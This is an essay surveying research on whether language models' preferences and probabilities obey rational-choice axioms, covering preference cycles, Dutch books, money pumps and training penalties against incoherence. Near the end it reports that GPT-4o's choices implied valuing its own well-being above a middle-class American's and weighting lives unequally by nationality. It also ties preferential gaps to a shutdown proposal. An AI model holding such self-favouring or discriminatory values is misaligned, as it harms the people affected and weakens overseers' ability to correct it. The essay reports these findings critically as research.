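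The Continuity prompts test only whether a model prefers a larger chance of the better prize. No finite set of choices can reveal a violation of Continuity. Suppose a tester offers a model a benefit in exchange for some risk of a catastrophe, and the model refuses at every risk tested, down to one in a billion. The model may violate Continuity by giving absolute priority to avoiding the catastrophe, or it may consider the catastrophe more than a billion times as bad as the benefit is good. The economist Isaiah Andrews makes the general point in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options.

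### Cycles and fitted utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that coherence increases with scale. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly in both orders and treated the proportion of answers favoring an outcome as the strength of the preference for it. They then fitted a utility function to the answers for some pairs and used it to predict the answers for the others.

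The chance that three random outcomes formed a preference cycle fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. To test the expected utility property, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller for larger models, even for events with no stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election.

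This is good evidence that large models' answers have a common structure. It is weaker evidence that the models obey the axioms, because a model with a small average error can still violate Independence when lotteries are nearly equal in value. Five hundred outcomes also form more than 20 million triples, so a cycle rate of 1% would mean about 200,000 cycles, and a single cycle is enough to make a model exploitable.

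Other studies also find that large violations of Transitivity are uncommon. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied it, with violations only in the chat and instruction-following versions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by the average and spread of their returns. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. However, adding an investment that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns extra options on a menu, unlike the Independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

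### What a forced choice conceals

None of these results shows that models lack preferential gaps. Buchanan and Foster measure "completeness" by the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on the menu, and Mazeika and colleagues measure it by how decisively a model chooses. But an agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies Completeness without choosing decisively, and an agent with a preferential gap may choose decisively out of habit.

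When some models have no clear preference between two outcomes, they always answer "A", or always "B", whichever outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that option. They count such answers as an even split and show that utility functions then fit the models' other choices better. This supports the view that the model prefers neither outcome, but doesn't show whether it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. Slightly improving one outcome could show which it is, since only a model with a gap might still answer "A" every time.

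Averaging over the two orders can also hide that a model is exploitable. Suppose a model always answers "A" when choosing between an apple and an orange, even if one of them comes with the loss of a penny. A trader can label the orange "A" to make the model give up its apple, then label the apple minus a penny "A" to make it swap back. This money pump works every time, whereas it only *might* work on an agent with gaps in its preferences. Yet the model appears to have no preference either way in the averaged data.

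### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences like those in *Utility Engineering* survive small changes. They took 100 outcomes from that paper and wrote seven versions of each, increasing whatever made the outcome worth choosing from one version to the next. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often against the same alternative.

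The 16 model configurations passed this test in only 59.5% of cases on average. When they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, but they didn't apply that ranking consistently when comparing the versions with something else.

The test is strict, because a series fails if the model chooses an improved version even one fewer time in 20 tries. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of such a drop, about 39% of series would fail. A drop from 11 choices out of 20 to 10 also doesn't establish a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues reply that models usually answered the same way nearly every time, so random variation between close options can't explain most of the failures.

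The test can also be too lenient, since a model passes if it ignores the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its choices barely changed from the worst version to the best. It may have had preferences too strong for the improvements to reverse, or gaps in its preferences too large for them to close.

Scale had no clear effect. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, compared with 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.6% and 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. These results are compatible with the falling cycle rate, because models can become more consistent about large differences in value without becoming more consistent about small ones. Random triples mostly contain outcomes of very different value, while Ajayi and colleagues compared versions that differ only slightly.

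### Wording and personas

An answer that depends on the wording of a question may not reflect a preference at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan 2025) raises this problem for surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may depend on the survey's design. Mazeika and colleagues tested their own results for this problem by translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels and placing the questions inside long programming logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This answers the objection that the utilities are arbitrary, but two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about many close pairs. Buchanan and Foster similarly found that moving an option to another place on the menu could change how much a model valued it, but that this affected the ranking only when two options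 were nearly tied.

Personas make a larger difference. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they were mildly afraid, the models never gambled. Their compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so the persona changed their preferences more than it made those preferences inconsistent. But an exploiter who could switch the persona between trades could take their money. Suppose a model holds a ticket with a 50% chance of $100. It sells the ticket for $40 in its fearful persona and buys it back for $49 in its normal one. The model loses $9 even though each persona's preferences can satisfy every axiom.

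Andrews suggests giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that role. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model is coherent in a given role, but it doesn't show how coherent a deployed system will be if its users can change its role.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model may also say it prefers something but act differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models state with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these choices are still hypothetical, since a model told that it controls a runaway trolley doesn't actually control one.

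Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks that the models chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then answered it. In another, it picked a shorter or longer version of the same task, such as sorting names or inventing metaphors. In the third, it chose between two pieces of professional work and began the one it chose. The researchers randomised the order of the options and corrected for models' tendency to favour one position. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models.

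This is the best reply to the objection that models are coherent only in what they say. The stakes were still small, because a choice affected only the next few minutes of work. Other evidence suggests that such preferences have limited influence on behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of open-ended questions, so the utilities left many of their free choices unexplained.

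### Probabilities that don't add up

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested the newest models in these studies. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by treating the answers as prices.

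In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. A bettor could buy a £1 ticket on each range for a total of 78.33p and sell a £1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67p. The payouts would always cancel, leaving a profit of 3.34p on total stakes of £3.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 21p per £100 staked for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to £19.94 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Claude and GPT-5.6 models all fell between these two, so they were less coherent than the older GPT-OSS-120B. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

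Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. 95% of its answers were identical each time they asked, so random variation wasn't the main cause of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks had a large effect. Incoherence rose when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and it rose most when the user offered a gut feeling of 70% or expressed optimism about the stock. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The model can therefore give consistent probabilities when it sees the related questions together, but it can't compare them across separate sessions.

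*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives one reason why a model's answers might vary with the form of the question. Suppose half the writers in a model's training data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it wrote 70% of the formal texts, and those who deny it wrote 70% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a 70% probability in a formal conversation and 30% in an informal one. More data of the same kind won't remove the difference, because the model is already predicting the texts correctly. But a user's style is no evidence about the claim, so a bettor could buy a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true for 30p in an informal conversation and sell it back for 70p in a formal one.

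*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the stronger claim that any next-word predictor must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if this is true, the results for GPT-OSS-120B show that these faults can be tiny.

These bettors are imaginary, and a model that states a probability hasn't offered to bet at that price. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) went further and showed how to construct both Dutch books and money pumps from models' incoherent answers. They also proposed correcting the answers after the model produces them.

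### Training against incoherence

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to penalise incoherence during training. A trainer can check a model's answers against the axioms without knowing which answers are right or what the model ought to value.

For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure loss that a bettor could inflict. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if he bets against the event. Let 1ᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

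L(p) = max over b of min over states of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ),

where the absolute values of the stakes may add up to at most 1. Without this limit, a bettor with any guaranteed profit could increase it indefinitely by raising his stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats the existence of a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test.

Suppose a model gives a server a 70% chance of failing tonight and a 50% chance of not failing. The bettor stakes −0.5 on each event. If the server fails, he loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on the first bet and gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the second. If it doesn't fail, he gains 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on the first and loses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the second. He makes 0.10 either way, and no other stakes guarantee more, so L(p) = 0.10. Lowering each probability by 0.10, to 60% and 40%, is also the smallest change that would make them coherent.

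Andrews's penalty for preferences uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about choices from a budget. Suppose apples cost £2 and pears £1 on Monday, and the prices swap on Tuesday. A model spends £10 each day, buying four apples and two pears on Monday and two apples and four pears on Tuesday. On each day, it could have bought the other day's basket for £8, so no utility function that always rises with extra fruit fits both choices. The usual score for such data is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradictions disappear, which is 0.8 here. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in four kinds of budget choice, higher than human subjects.

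A third penalty tests whether one probability distribution and one utility function can together explain a model's investments. This is the closest of the three to Savage's theory. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied this test to language models.

An agent with preferential gaps could buy both baskets of fruit without ever choosing a basket it liked less than another it could afford. Training with a penalty based on Afriat's theorem would therefore tend to remove such gaps, which would be a mistake if designers wanted them, as they do in Thornley's shutdown proposal. Andrews notes that a trainer could use weaker axioms, for example to allow aversion to unknown odds.

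Dragonevskiy tried a similar penalty on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, for contradictions between a claim and its negation and between two ways of asking the same question. The typical sure loss from a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four training runs made the model much less accurate. The model could avoid the penalty by giving every claim a probability of 50%, or by making confident, consistent claims that had little to do with the truth. Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewarded accurate probabilities on known facts. Eight of ten new runs avoided the large drop in accuracy, and average accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on the facts alone. With a model of seven billion parameters, the drop still occurred in one run in four.

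A reward for accuracy can correct a model's beliefs in this way, but not its aims. Andrews stresses that a model may satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. A model that followed those exchange rates perfectly would incur no penalty for incoherence.
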